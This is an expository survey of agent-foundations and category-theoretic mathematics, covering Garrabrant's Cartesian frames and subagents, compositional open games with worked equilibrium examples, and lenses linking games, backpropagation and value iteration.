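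An agent can observe a fallible forecast of its action and still control that action if the worlds record the two separately. The option of acting contrary to the forecast can then be an ordinary row in which the forecast is wrong. If that row is removed, the agent can still read the forecast in the everyday sense, but it no longer observes it in Garrabrant's sense, which requires an option for every conditional policy. The theorem therefore limits what an agent can freely react to, but the agent may still know what it is going to do.

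This definition of observation has some odd consequences. An agent with only one option observes everything, because every conditional policy reduces to that option. An agent that chooses the world directly observes only trivial sets, those that contain all the worlds it could choose or none of them. What an agent observes also depends on how much detail the worlds include. Suppose the agent can check the weather, but doing so makes it late. If the worlds include lateness, then on a rainy day "carry an umbrella only in rain" leads to a different world from "always carry an umbrella", so rain is not observable. Rain becomes observable if lateness is left out.

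Category theory makes some of these facts easier to prove. Let 1_S be the frame with a single row that lists the worlds in S, one per column. A morphism from 1_S to C picks out a row of C whose entries all lie in S, so S is ensurable in C exactly when such a morphism exists. If there is also a morphism from C to D, composing the two gives one from 1_S to D, so D's agent can ensure anything that C's agent can. The same is true of control.

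Observability doesn't carry over in this way. If the umbrella agent gains a machine that makes it rain, the old frame still has a morphism to the new one, but the sunny column now contains a rainy world, so the agent no longer observes the weather. S is observable exactly when the frame is equivalent to a product C₀ & C₁, where all the worlds in C₀ lie inside S and all those in C₁ lie outside it. The umbrella table is such a product of a rainy frame and a sunny one.

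### Agents inside agents

A company can be one agent at one level of description and many agents at another. Garrabrant and colleagues define a subagent in several equivalent ways, and they consider this definition the most intriguing part of the theory.

The categorical definition of a subagent uses the frame ⊥, whose agent chooses a world and whose environment has a single option. A morphism from C to ⊥ sends that single option to a column e of C. This determines the rest of the morphism, which sends each option a of C's agent to the world a·e. The morphisms from C to ⊥ therefore correspond exactly to the columns of C. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, meaning that it equals a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. In terms of matrices, for every column e of C there must be a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D with h(f) = e.

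For C to be a subagent of D, the morphisms from C to D must together reach every column of C, so the existence of a morphism isn't enough. In the example of the driver choosing a road, a forecast that rules out rain makes the agent "stronger", so there is a morphism from the original frame to the frame without the rain column. But the driver without the forecast is not a subagent of the driver with it, because the rain column contains a 1 and the frame without that column doesn't.

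In the currying form, which is easier to picture, C is a subagent of D = (B, F, ⋆) if C's agent plays an inner game whose outcomes are D's options. The inner game is a matrix M with rows X, columns Y and an option x⋄y of D in each position. Combining M with D gives a frame D°(M) with rows X and columns Y × F, where row x and column (y, f) lead to the world (x⋄y)⋆f. Formally, C is a subagent of D if C is equivalent to D°(M) for some M. For example, let D be the team of Jack and Kate, and let M have Jack's votes as rows, Kate's votes as columns and the resulting pairs of votes as entries. Then D°(M) is Jack's own frame, with Kate and Luke in his environment.

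To get from the categorical form to the currying form, let the rows of M be C's options and its columns all the morphisms (g, h) from C to D, with the entry g(a) in row a. The entries of D°(M) are g(a)⋆f, which equals a·h(f) by the definition of a morphism, so every column of D°(M) is a copy of a column of C. By the categorical condition, every column of C appears this way, so the two frames match once duplicate columns are merged. Conversely, each column y of M gives a morphism from D°(M) to D that sends x to x⋄y and f back to (y, f). Together, these morphisms reach every column of D°(M).

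There are two special kinds of subagent, and both definitions work up to biextensional equivalence:

- **Additive:** C has the same environment as D and a subset of D's options. The driver who has promised not to take the country road is an additive subagent of the driver who hasn't. Adding the missing options back recovers D.
- **Multiplicative:** there are sets X, Y and Z and a function that gives a world for each triple (x, y, z). D's agent chooses both x and y and its environment chooses z, while C's agent chooses only x and its environment chooses y and z. Jack is a multiplicative subagent of the team of Jack and Kate.

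### The Decomposition Theorem

The two special kinds are enough to build every subagent.

**Theorem.** C is a subagent of D if and only if there is a frame T such that C is a multiplicative subagent of T and T is an additive subagent of D.

*Proof, left to right.* Suppose C is a subagent of D.

1. By the currying form, C is equivalent to D°(M) for some inner game M.
2. Let T be D with only those options that appear as entries of M. T is an additive subagent of D.
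3. D°(M) uses no other options of D, so D°(M) = T°(M).
4. Consider the frame whose rows are the pairs (x, y), whose columns are D's columns f, and whose worlds are (x⋄y)⋆f. Each of its rows copies a row of T, and every row of T is copied at least once, because T has only options that appear in M. The frame is therefore equivalent to T.
5. Moving y from the agent to the environment turns this frame into T°(M), which is equivalent to C. C is therefore a multiplicative subagent of T.

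*Right to left.* Suppose T exists.

1. C is a subagent of T, because each fixed y gives a morphism that sends x to (x, y) and z back to (y, z), and together these reach every column of C.
2. T is a subagent of D, because the morphism that includes T's options in D's and leaves the environment alone reaches every column of T.
3. Any morphism from C to ⊥ therefore factors through T, and its second half, which runs from T to ⊥, factors through D. So the whole morphism factors through D. ∎

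The proof printed in the 2021 paper covers only the first direction, but the second follows from claims proved earlier in the paper.

A small change to the voting example shows why both steps can be necessary. Suppose Kate never votes in favour when Jack does. Her two possible rules give this inner game:

| | Kate always votes against | Kate does the opposite of Jack |
|---|---|---|
| Jack in favour | only Jack | only Jack |
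| Jack against | neither | only Kate |

"Both in favour" doesn't appear, so T is the team after committing never to vote in favour together. Jack is one member of that team. He isn't a multiplicative subagent of the original team, because the original team can reach the world JK and his frame doesn't contain it. He isn't an additive subagent either, because his environment includes Kate's rule as well as Luke's vote. The theorem splits the difference between Jack and the original team into two steps, in which the team makes its commitment and Kate then becomes part of the environment.

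### Time from a matrix

A frame has no built-in notion of time, but the incompatibility theorem suggests a temporal order, since whatever an agent observes must already be beyond its control. The last post in the sequence, *Time in Cartesian Frames*, turns this idea into a definition.

Externalising is an operation that hands part of the agent's choice to the environment. It divides the agent's options into groups. In the new frame, the environment chooses the group, and the agent chooses a plan that picks one option from each group. The new agent is a multiplicative subagent of the old one.

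In the post's example, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number, with Yosef choosing the first and third digits and Zoe the second. Yosef's frame has eight rows, because he has two options for the first digit and four rules for the third (write 0, write 1, copy Zoe's digit or reverse it). It has four columns, because Zoe has the same four rules for responding to his first digit. Yosef can't observe the second digit in this frame. An observable set must contain either all of a column's outcomes or none of them, but in the column where Zoe copies his first digit, the second digit is 0 in some rows and 1 in others.

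Externalising the first digit puts Yosef's options into two groups of four, so he has 4 × 4 = 16 plans. After duplicates are merged, the environment's options are the four possible values of the first two digits. Yosef can now observe the second digit. He no longer controls the first digit, but he has more rows than before because his third digit can now depend on both of the others in any way. In the original frame, many of those plans would have been duplicates because he had already fixed the first digit himself.

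More generally, a moment in time is a partition of the worlds that groups together all the histories that agree up to that moment. Later moments give finer partitions. Externalising each partition in turn gives a series of frames, each a multiplicative subagent of the one before. The post proves that what the agent can control shrinks along the series, while what it can observe grows.

To prove the result for control, suppose the earlier agent chooses a pair (x, y), its environment chooses z, and the later agent chooses only x. If x keeps the world in S for every y and z, then the earlier agent can pick the same x with any y and keep the world in S for every z. So whatever the later agent can ensure, the earlier agent could ensure too, and the same argument works for prevention. For observation, the later agent builds its conditional plan one group at a time. In each group, it takes two of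 the earlier agent's plans that agree there with the plans it wants to combine, and copies what the earlier agent's conditional plan does in that group.

Each frame in the series describes everything the agent does from a given moment onwards. Past choices also stay in the matrix. After Yosef writes his first digit, his frame still contains worlds where that digit is 0 and worlds where it is 1, and his plan has to cover both.

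The definition falls short of the original aim, which was to infer the order of moves from an unlabelled matrix. Someone still has to supply the partitions, and the theorem then describes how control and observation change from one to the next. Garrabrant suggests avoiding this requirement by collecting all the pairs of partitions where some part of the agent can choose the first while observing the second, and seeing how fine each can be. Garrabrant expects the resulting trade-off to look a lot like time, but has not worked it out.

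In a comment under the same post, Garrabrant discusses a decision problem where an agent receives a proof of what it will do and must then choose what to do. Garrabrant would like to say that the agent decides how to respond to the proof before the proof exists, in a "logical" order of events that may differ from the physical one. On this view, the full proof would not be a true input to the agent, which fits the incompatibility theorem. No theorem about frames yet defines logical time.

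### Infinite frames and computer-checked proofs

An early attempt to formalise these results in higher-order logic, the language of the HOL family of proof assistants, had a problem with infinite frames because it required the objects of a category to form a set. If any set can serve as an agent's options, then so can any set of frames. Each set of frames would give a different frame, so there would be at least as many frames as sets of frames. But by Cantor's theorem, every set has more subsets than elements, so the frames over a given W can't form a set.

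Ordinary mathematics avoids the contradiction by treating the collection of all frames as a class, which is too large to be a set. The simplest repair in higher-order logic is to allow only finite frames. Two finite frames have only finitely many morphisms between them, so tensors and the other operations on finite frames always produce finite frames. Garrabrant mostly had finite cases in mind, so he thought little would be lost. The restriction would matter if the theory were extended to game theory, where an agent that can randomise between two actions has infinitely many options.

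### Missing pieces and the move to factored sets

These theorems provide a precise way to compare two descriptions of the same situation. We can use them to determine whether one agent is part of another, and how a promise or a change of boundary affects an agent's control. They can't be used to find the agents in a neural network, because a frame takes the choice of agent as given.

Garrabrant and colleagues hope to use frames to study whether rational individuals can form an irrational group, and how far a group's success depends on each member sharing its goals. Frames can already describe the options of the group and its members, but neither question has a theorem yet because rationality and shared goals need probabilities and preferences, which the theory leaves out. In the paper, they also ask whether the subagents of a frame can be generated in an orderly way, and call for a purely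 categorical version of the theory. Garrabrant makes a similar request in a list of future directions posted under *Time in Cartesian Frames*, and expects that someone more proficient in category theory could rebuild the framework and greatly improve it.

A harder problem on Garrabrant's list is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as a distant digit of π. A frame starts from a set of possible worlds, but a digit of π is the same in all of them, so the matrix cannot represent an agent's uncertainty about it. Garrabrant calls this a major open problem. The problem matters for the cases that motivated the theory, because an agent that reasons about its own program is often uncertain in this way.

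Garrabrant's next project was finite factored sets. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a podcast interview with Filan, he says he has long wanted to remove a loop that appears whenever an agent plans. The agent's model of the future affects its choice, and its choice affects the future. The loop may disappear if the model is a coarser version of the future and comes earlier in time, so Garrabrant wanted a theory that handles time and levels of description together. Frames treat both, but separately.

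Garrabrant told Filan that much of the work on frames could, with luck, be ported to factored sets, and gave subagents as an example. In frames, C is a subagent of D when every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, where ⊥ stands roughly for the world. In factored sets, C, D and the world W become partitions, and C is a subagent of D when D screens off C from W. Once we know what D does, learning about C gives us no further information about the world. For example, if a team acts only through its official decisions, those decisions screen off its internal discussions from the world.

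This pairs two definitions but does not give a functor between frames and factored sets. Screening off is symmetric in C and W, so the world W counts as a subagent of D whenever C does. The definition in frames has no such symmetry, and Garrabrant concedes that something may be lost in the translation. The new definition also applies to partitions that nobody would call agents. Garrabrant sees some value in that generality, but admits to being a little more confused than before about how to define an agent in factored sets.

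## How does compositional game theory build a game from parts?

Game theory starts from preferences, which Cartesian frames leave out. A classical game consists of players, a set of choices for each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of choices. A strategy profile, which has one strategy for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could get a higher payoff by being the only one to change strategy. These definitions all refer to the complete game, so if a third firm enters a market with two firms, an economist has to write out a larger payoff table and look for its equilibria from scratch.

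In *Compositional Game Theory* (2016), Ghani, Hedges and colleagues set out to build games from small parts that fit together, as programmers build software. They give reasons to expect this to fail, because a whole game can behave in ways that its parts do not. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does best by defecting, although a single agent controlling both would cooperate. Cooperation is never an equilibrium in a single round, but it can become one if the players repeat the game indefinitely. A precursor, *String diagrams for game theory* (2015), already contains the idea that overcomes this problem, which is to make every part of a game, including its equilibrium condition, depend on a description of what happens next.

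### Open games

An open game is a fragment of a game with gaps where the rest would go. The notation G: (X, S) → (Y, R) lists the four sets of values that cross its boundary:

- X contains what the players in the fragment can observe before they move.
- Y contains the moves that come out of the fragment.
- R contains the payoffs that come back in response to those moves.
- S contains the payoffs that the fragment hands back to whatever came before it.

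Observations and moves run forward in time, while payoffs run backward because players reason now about what they will receive later. Payoffs are usually real numbers, but the definition allows them to come from any set.

The open game itself has four components:

- a set Σ of strategy profiles;
- a play function P, which gives the move P(σ, x) in Y when the players use profile σ and observe x;
- a coplay function C, which gives the payoff C(σ, x, r) in S that the fragment hands back when it receives r;
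- a best-response relation B(x, k) on Σ for each context (x, k).

A context comes from outside the fragment and consists of a past, x, which supplies the observation, and a future, k, a function from Y to R that turns each possible move into a payoff. A pair (σ, σ′) belongs to the best-response relation B(x, k) if every player's strategy in σ′ is optimal in that context when all the other players stick to σ. A fixed point of this relation is a profile that is a best response to itself, and so an equilibrium in that context.

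Ghani and colleagues explain coplay, the least familiar component, with an example. You give money to a friend who knows about wine and ask for a bottle of champagne. The friend observes the money, chooses a shop and brings a bottle back. The friend's coplay function turns what the shop returns into what you receive. For a fixed strategy, play and coplay form a lens, which is a pair of maps, one going forward and one going back.

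The future may involve any number of other players, but a context represents them all with the single function k. Otherwise, the definition of an open game would have to refer to every other open game that might surround it.

Every player enters the game through a basic piece called a decision. In a decision, one player observes x, chooses y and wants the largest possible real payoff. A strategy is a function from X to Y, play applies that function to x, and coplay returns nothing. A strategy σ′ is a best response in the context (x, k) exactly when σ′(x) maximises k. The old strategy σ doesn't matter, because the decision contains no other players to respond to.

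The remaining basic pieces have no players. Some apply ordinary functions, such as a payoff table. Others, called counits, take a value travelling forward and send it back as an earlier player's payoff. No basic piece without players does the reverse by turning a future payoff into a present observation.

### Two decisions side by side

Parallel composition, written G₁ ⊗ G₂, represents simultaneous play. Its strategies are pairs (σ₁, σ₂), and both play and coplay work separately on each side. The fragments meet only in the best-response relation. Given observations x₁ and x₂ and a joint future k, the future of G₁ is

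k₁(y₁) = the first component of k(y₁, P₂(σ₂, x₂)),

and the future of G₂ is

k₂(y₂) = the second component of k(P₁(σ₁, x₁), y₂).

The pair (σ₁′, σ₂′) is a best response to (σ₁, σ₂) if each strategy in it is a best response in its own fragment's context. That context includes the other fragment's current strategy as a fixed part of the future.

To build the prisoner's dilemma, take two decisions in which there is nothing to observe and the moves are "cooperate" and "defect". A strategy is then simply a move. Ghani and colleagues use these payoffs, with player 1's first:

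| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players currently cooperate.

1. Player 2's cooperation becomes part of player 1's context, so k₁(cooperate) = 2 and k₁(defect) = 3.
2. Player 1's best response is to defect.
3. The game is symmetric, so player 2's best response is also to defect.

If player 2 currently defects instead, k₁ takes the values 0 and 1, and defecting is again better. Mutual defection is therefore the best response to every profile and the only fixed point.

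The table of payoffs is the context k, so the same pair of decisions can become a different game. In a coordination game that Ghani and colleagues call Meeting in New York, both players get 1 if their moves match and 0 otherwise. In matching pennies, player 1 gets 1 if the moves match and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. Calling the two moves A and B (cooperate and defect in the dilemma), the best responses are:

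| Current profile | Prisoner's dilemma | Meeting in New York | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | B, B | A, A | A, B |
| A, B | B, B | B, A | B, B |
| B, A | B, B | A, B | A, A |
| B, B | B, B | B, B | B, A |

A fixed point is a row where an entry equals the current profile. The dilemma has one, the meeting game has two, and matching pennies has none because its best responses cycle.

A strategy profile (σ₁, σ₂) is a fixed point when σ₁ maximises player 1's payoff against σ₂ and σ₂ maximises player 2's payoff against σ₁. The fixed points are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomisation. Ghani and colleagues state this result for any number of players and any payoff function.

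Players in an open game can pick moves by a rule other than "maximise k", such as "choose y so that k(y) = y". If each player's outcome is the other player's move, a player with this rule wants to match the other. Two such players have the same best responses as in Meeting in New York. If the second player wants to differ instead, the result is matching pennies.

### One game after another

Sequential composition joins G: (X, S) → (Y, R) to H: (Y, R) → (Z, Q), where G's moves are H's observations. A strategy for the whole is a pair (σ, τ), and an outside context is a pair (x, k). For H, the past is P_G(σ, x), the move that G makes under σ, and the future is still k. For G, the past is still x, but its future changes to

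k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y))).

G makes a move y, H responds with the move P_H(τ, y), the outside world returns a payoff, and H's coplay function converts that payoff into the one G receives. So G's context now includes H and the strategies of H's players.

A small market game illustrates the rule. An entrant chooses whether to enter a market or stay out. The incumbent observes this choice and plans either to fight entry or to accommodate it. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, both get −1 when the incumbent fights and 1 when the incumbent accommodates. Let G be the entrant's decision and H contain the incumbent, the payoffs and the wiring that returns the entrant's payoff. If the incumbent plans to fight, k′(out) = 0 and k′(in) = −1. If it plans to accommodate, k′(out) is still 0 but k′(in) = 1.

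| Entrant, incumbent's plan | Entrant's best responses | Incumbent's best responses | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out, fight | Out | Either plan | Yes |
| Out, accommodate | In | Either plan | No |
| In, fight | Out | Accommodate | No |
| In, accommodate | In | Accommodate | Yes |

The composite again has the correct Nash equilibria, and Ghani and colleagues state the general result for finite games in which players move one at a time and observe every earlier move. A game can also combine the two operations, as in their example of a tyre maker that sets a price and two rival carmakers that observe it before choosing their output simultaneously.

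### Empty threats

The equilibrium "out, fight" depends on a threat that the incumbent would not want to carry out. The best-response relation allows it because H's context contains only the move that the entrant actually makes. Since the entrant stays out, the relation places no condition on what the incumbent would do after entry. Game theorists exclude such cases with subgame perfection, which requires a strategy to be optimal at every point the game could reach, but sequential composition doesn't impose this requirement.

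*Morphisms of open games* (Hedges, 2017) reports an earlier attempt to build subgame perfection into the sequential operator. The modified operator does not combine properly with parallel composition, so string diagrams would no longer work. Hedges instead keeps the original operator and defines a state as a strategy and a future such that the strategy is an equilibrium for every possible past. In the market game, "accommodate" is a state of H, but "fight" is not, because it is not an equilibrium after entry. Given "accommodate", the entrant's only state is "in". Joining the two states gives "in, accommodate", the subgame-perfect equilibrium. The other equilibrium is a state of the whole game that doesn't split into states of the parts.

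Hedges proves that in any finite game where players move in turn with perfect information, the states of the whole game are its Nash equilibria, and those that split into states of the stages are its subgame-perfect equilibria. Hedges also works through a richer market game, in which both firms choose simultaneously whether to fight after entry. It has one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the entrant enters and both firms accommodate, and two other Nash equilibria, in which the threat of a fight keeps the entrant out. The game ends at once if the entrant stays out, so Hedges adds an operation in which earlier moves determine which of two games the players face.

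Ghani, Kupke and colleagues (2017), in *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games*, solve the problem with an operator that makes a game conditional on earlier moves. A strategy in the new game consists of one strategy of the old game for each possible earlier move, and all of them have to be optimal, including those for moves that nobody makes. They then define an infinitely repeated game as one round followed by the same infinite game, conditional on what happened in that round. A strategy specifies what to do after every finite history, and the payoff can be any function of the infinite sequence of moves, so the modeller doesn't have to choose a discount rate in advance. Combining the two papers requires care, because the sequential rule printed in this one requires the later strategy to be optimal after every strategy of the earlier game, while the rule used for the market game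 above requires this only for the earlier strategy in use.

### What the parts do not determine

All three games in the earlier table come from the same two decisions, so the equilibria of the parts can't determine those of the whole. A decision has equilibria only in a context. Hedges shows that choosing a future for each player separately and combining the results produces only games where each player's payoff depends on no one else's move, which are unrelated maximisation problems. When players interact, each player's context has to be worked out from the joint future and the other players' strategies. The theory therefore composes best-response relations, which cover all contexts, and the equilibria follow once the whole game is assembled.

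A fragment's behaviour outside equilibrium matters too. Bolt, Hedges and Winschel (2018), in *The algebra of predicting agents*, compare a wire, which passes a value on, with an agent that predicts the value and passes on the prediction. The agent's only aim is to be right, so in every equilibrium the prediction equals the value and the two fragments behave identically. Now suppose a player chooses "left" or "right" and receives 10 if the fragment outputs "left" and 0 if it outputs "right". The only equilibrium with the wire is "left", but "right" is also an equilibrium with the predictor. If the predictor expects "right", the player takes that prediction as given, so changing to "left" would still bring 0. Bolt and colleagues conclude that behaving identically in every equilibrium is too weak a form of equivalence, because composition does not preserve it.

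Ghani and colleagues use a stricter equivalence. Composition is associative only up to the bracketing of strategy sets, so they count two open games as equal when a one-to-one match between their strategies preserves play, coplay and best responses. But this too has an odd result, making the completed prisoner's dilemma equal to a game in which a single player chooses a number from 1 to 4 and receives that amount. Both games have four strategy profiles, one of which is the best response to every profile, and the equivalence does not depend on the number of players. Hedges avoids this by keeping the maps between games instead of declaring matched games equal.

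Hedges expects at least two useful and different kinds of map between open games. *Category of strategic games and presheaf corresponding to solution concepts* (2026) takes a separate approach and treats complete games as the objects of a category. A map between games in that category does not always give a well-defined function between their sets of Nash equilibria, so the paper uses relations instead. Equilibria are therefore hard to carry from one game to another, even without involving other theories of agency.

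Parallel and sequential composition also build in a solution concept, because both assume Nash-style reasoning, where each side takes the other's strategy as known. A classical game can instead be written down first and analysed later with any notion of equilibrium. *The game semantics of game theory* (2019) uses a more abstract notion of context. Sequential composition then needs only a rule that assigns contexts, but parallel composition also needs a way to extract each fragment's context from a joint one.

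*Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory* (Hedges, Shprits and colleagues, 2016) introduced economists to string diagrams of open games. The diagrams show how information and payoffs flow, but they don't show the equilibria. Hedges accepts this as a reasonable complaint, since answering almost any strategic question still means calculating the best-response relation, which is tedious and easy to get wrong by hand.

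Matching pennies has an equilibrium only if players can randomise, which the original definition of open games doesn't allow. *Bayesian open games* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2019) extends the definition to random strategies, random environments and players who lack information about the game. The journal version gives the example of a bidder who doesn't know how many others are in an auction. Economists routinely need all three extensions, so the original theory was of limited use to them.

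### Approximate equilibria

Exact equilibria can take too much computation to find, and real payoffs are rarely known exactly. In *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, Ghani (2025) asks whether approximation respects composition. A move is usually called ε-optimal if its payoff is within ε of the best available. Ghani instead calls a strategy an approximate equilibrium for a future k if it is an exact equilibrium for some future k′ that is always within ε of k. For a single decision with finitely many moves, every ε-optimal move is approximate in this sense, and every approximate move is 2ε-optimal.

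The prisoner's dilemma shows where the factor of two comes from. The payoff for cooperating is always 1 less than the payoff for defecting. Adding ½ to the first and subtracting ½ from the second closes the gap, so at ε = ½ all four profiles are approximate equilibria. For any smaller ε, mutual defection is the only approximate equilibrium.

For parallel composition, Ghani proves that approximating the whole gives the same equilibria as approximating the parts, provided that one can always tell whether two moves are the same, as one can in a finite game. The distance between two games is the smallest ε for which the equilibria of each are ε-approximate equilibria of the other (strictly, the infimum of such values). Ghani's result then implies that replacing every part of a parallel game with one at most ε away changes the whole by at most ε, however many parts there are.

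For sequential composition, Ghani proves only that every approximate equilibrium of the whole is an equilibrium of the composite of the approximated parts, as long as the coplay functions never magnify differences in payoff. Ghani thinks the converse is unlikely to be provable, and it fails in the market game above. All of that game's payoffs are inside it, so there are no outside payoffs to adjust, and its approximate equilibria are just its two exact ones. But if we approximate the entrant's decision separately with ε = ½, the gap between payoffs of 0 and 1 closes, and staying out becomes acceptable even when the incumbent would accommodate. The composite of the approximated parts therefore has a third equilibrium, "out, accommodate". The example also shows that a modeller who wants a useful approximation has to leave the payoffs outside the game, as part of its context.

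Ghani states that replacing parts of a sequential game can increase the distance between the whole games by a bounded amount, but gives neither the bound nor a proof. So far, the bound has been proved only for games composed in parallel.

### Games on Petri nets

Open games describe how information and payoffs pass between decisions. In many real systems, the result of one interaction also determines which interactions can happen next, and with what resources. *Game Petri Nets* (Zhu, 2026) models this with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens sit at places and transitions consume some tokens and produce others. Zhu puts a small game at some places. When the players finish a game, its outcome becomes tokens, which may start another game, start several at once, or wait until a second game finishes.

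Zhu says that open games compose exactly and algebraically but have no built-in way to represent shared resources, synchronisation, or which situations a system can reach. In a Petri net, a guard (a condition that blocks a transition) can make a bad outcome provably unreachable whatever the players do. Changing the players' payoffs can make that outcome less attractive but can't rule it out. Zhu's comparison table gives the new model full marks in every column, with one qualification, but most of the columns are strengths of Petri nets. Zhu nevertheless treats the two approaches as complementary and suggests using open games to describe the flow of information inside a single place in a Petri net.

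They also handle the future in similar ways. When only one game is active at a time, Zhu proves that a profile that depends only on the current place is a global equilibrium exactly when it is an equilibrium of every local game with the value of what comes next added to the local payoffs. This added value plays the same role as k′ in sequential composition. Zhu identifies the result as a version of the one-shot deviation principle, a standard result in dynamic game theory. In practice, the computation needed to solve the system is a sum over the local games instead of a product. In earlier work on a company network with 39 segments, splitting up the model reduced the number of tree nodes from about 10²⁵ to about 10⁴.

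### Software

Ghani and colleagues developed their definitions alongside a prototype in the programming language Haskell. They describe work on three connected tools: an editor for string diagrams, a compiler that turns the diagrams into algebraic expressions, and an engine that simulates games and checks equilibria. Jules Hedges, Philipp Zahn, André Videla and Sjoerd Visscher wrote *Open Games in Haskell*, a public code library that implements open games.

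Both Ghani and colleagues and Hedges work through small examples, such as the games above, and neither paper reports solving a large economic model with the software. *Monetary Macro Accounting Theory* (Menéndez and Winschel, 2025) proposes more ambitious uses, including national accounting systems, smart contracts (agreements that run as programs on a blockchain) and statistical models of an economy. Ghani and colleagues also hope that algorithms could find a game's equilibria faster by using the way it was assembled, since the known results showing that equilibria are hard to compute usually concern games given as a single block. Ghani's approximation theory is a natural candidate for such software, but it has yet to be implemented.

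## Do games, learning and Bayesian inference share one structure?

Open games send moves forward and payoffs back. Similarly, a neural network in training calculates a prediction, then sends a correction back through its layers. In Bayesian inference, a model predicts observations from their causes, and an actual observation then changes beliefs about the causes. Researchers in categorical cybernetics describe all three with lenses, the pairs of maps that appeared above as play and coplay.

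### How lenses compose

A lens from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) consists of a forward map f from X to Y and a backward map f′ from X × Y′ to X′. Smithe (2020), in *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically*, traces the idea to database theory. In a database, f might read the address in a customer's record, while f′ takes the old record and a new address and returns the updated record. f′ needs the old record because the new address doesn't determine the customer's name.

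Following this lens with a second lens (g, g′), from (Y, Y′) to (Z, Z′), gives a new lens with these maps:

- Forward: x ↦ g(f(x))
- Backward: (x, z′) ↦ f′(x, g′(f(x), z′))

If g reads the postcode from an address, the backward map changes a customer's postcode. It reads the old address, f(x), from the record, inserts the new postcode, and puts the updated address back in the record.

A function k from Y to Y′ assigns a response to every output. Combining it with the lens gives the function x ↦ f′(x, k(f(x))) from X to X′. If f is play and f′ is coplay, this is the formula that gave k′, the earlier fragment's future, when one open game followed another.

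Like lenses, morphisms of Cartesian frames have one map forward and one back. But their backward map doesn't depend on the forward map's input x, and the two maps have to satisfy an equation, which lenses don't require.

Lenses are harder to compose when their maps are random, because the composite calculates f(x) once on the way forward and again on the way back, and a random f could give two different results. *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026) avoids this by allowing only forward maps for which running the map once and copying the output is the same as running it on two copies of the input. Another solution is to use optics, a generalisation of lenses in which the forward map stores whatever the backward map will need, so f runs only once. For ordinary functions, optics and lenses are the same.

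### Adding a controller

Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, add a controller to the lens. A parametrised lens has a set of parameters P and a set of feedback values P′. Its forward map, P × X → Y, takes a parameter as well as an input. Its backward map, P × X × Y′ → P′ × X′, returns feedback to the controller as well as to whatever came before. When two parametrised lenses compose, the result has the parameters of both.

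| | Forward | Backward | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Moves | Payoffs | Strategies |
| Neural network | Predictions | Gradients | Weights |
| Decision process | Next state | Long-run reward | Policy |
| Bayesian model | Predicted observations | Updated beliefs | None in the basic version |

The table only matches terms between fields, but Capucci and colleagues also prove a result about games. They separate the decisions in a game from the goals of the people who make them, and describe a goal by a relation that specifies which choices count as good, given the outcome of every possible choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a lens whose backward map adds the two payoffs can connect both decisions to a single controller. The totals are 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so the controller chooses to cooperate in both decisions.

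Open games make this kind of change awkward because they treat a player and a decision as the same thing. Capucci and colleagues construct a functor from their games to open games that preserves sequential and parallel composition. This functor meets the standard for an embedding, although it connects two versions of game theory rather than two fields.

They also remark that agency is a property of the model and not of the system. Mathematically, a parametrised lens is an ordinary lens with some of its inputs set aside for a controller, and the modeller decides which inputs.

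### The chain rule backward

Take a network with two layers, each of which multiplies its input by one weight. The weights are p = 3 and q = 0.5, the input is x = 2, and the correct output is 1.

1. The first layer outputs px = 6, and the second outputs 0.5 × 6 = 3.
2. The squared error is (3 − 1)² = 4, and its derivative with respect to the output is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4.
3. The second layer's backward map multiplies this 4 by its input to get the gradient for q, 6 × 4 = 24. It also multiplies the 4 by its weight and passes the result, 0.5 × 4 = 2, to the first layer.
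4. The first layer's backward map gives the gradient for p, 2 × 2 = 4.

Gradient descent is another lens, which Capucci and colleagues attach to the parameters. Its forward map leaves each weight unchanged, and its backward map subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from it. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 2.96 and 0.26, and the output falls from 3 to about 1.54.

A functor sends every smooth function to a lens whose forward map is the function itself and whose backward map uses its derivative. Proving that this functor preserves composition requires the chain rule, so the theorem comes from calculus, and lenses are a way of organising it. The functor embeds differentiable functions in lenses, and the proof uses no facts about games.

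The comparison with games is still informative for the generative adversarial network that Capucci and colleagues describe. A generator produces images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The generator's weights follow gradient descent while the discriminator's follow gradient ascent, so the two have opposite goals. The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once for generated images and once for real ones. A lens keeps the weights of both copies the same by copying them on the forward pass and adding the gradients on the backward pass. This lens resembles the one that gave both prisoners a single controller, but Capucci and colleagues do not use the resemblance to prove that the network reaches an equilibrium.

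### Value iteration

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect rewards over time. In the simplest setting, the agent observes a state x, takes an action a, receives a reward U(x, a) and moves to a new state T(x, a). A reward n steps ahead has weight βⁿ, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. A policy π assigns an action to each state, and a value function V estimates the total discounted reward from each state onward.

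Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, turn a policy into a lens from (X, ℝ) to (X, ℝ):

- Forward: x ↦ T(x, π(x))
- Backward: (x, r) ↦ U(x, π(x)) + βr

Joining V to this lens gives V′(x) = U(x, π(x)) + βV(T(x, π(x))). This is the Bellman update, the standard way to improve an estimate of a policy's value.

For example, suppose a corridor has three squares, which are one, two and three steps from an exit. Leaving pays 1, nothing else pays, β is 0.9 and the policy is to walk towards the exit. Starting from an estimate of 0 everywhere, each further lens carries the reward back one square:

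| Lenses joined | One step away | Two steps away | Three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

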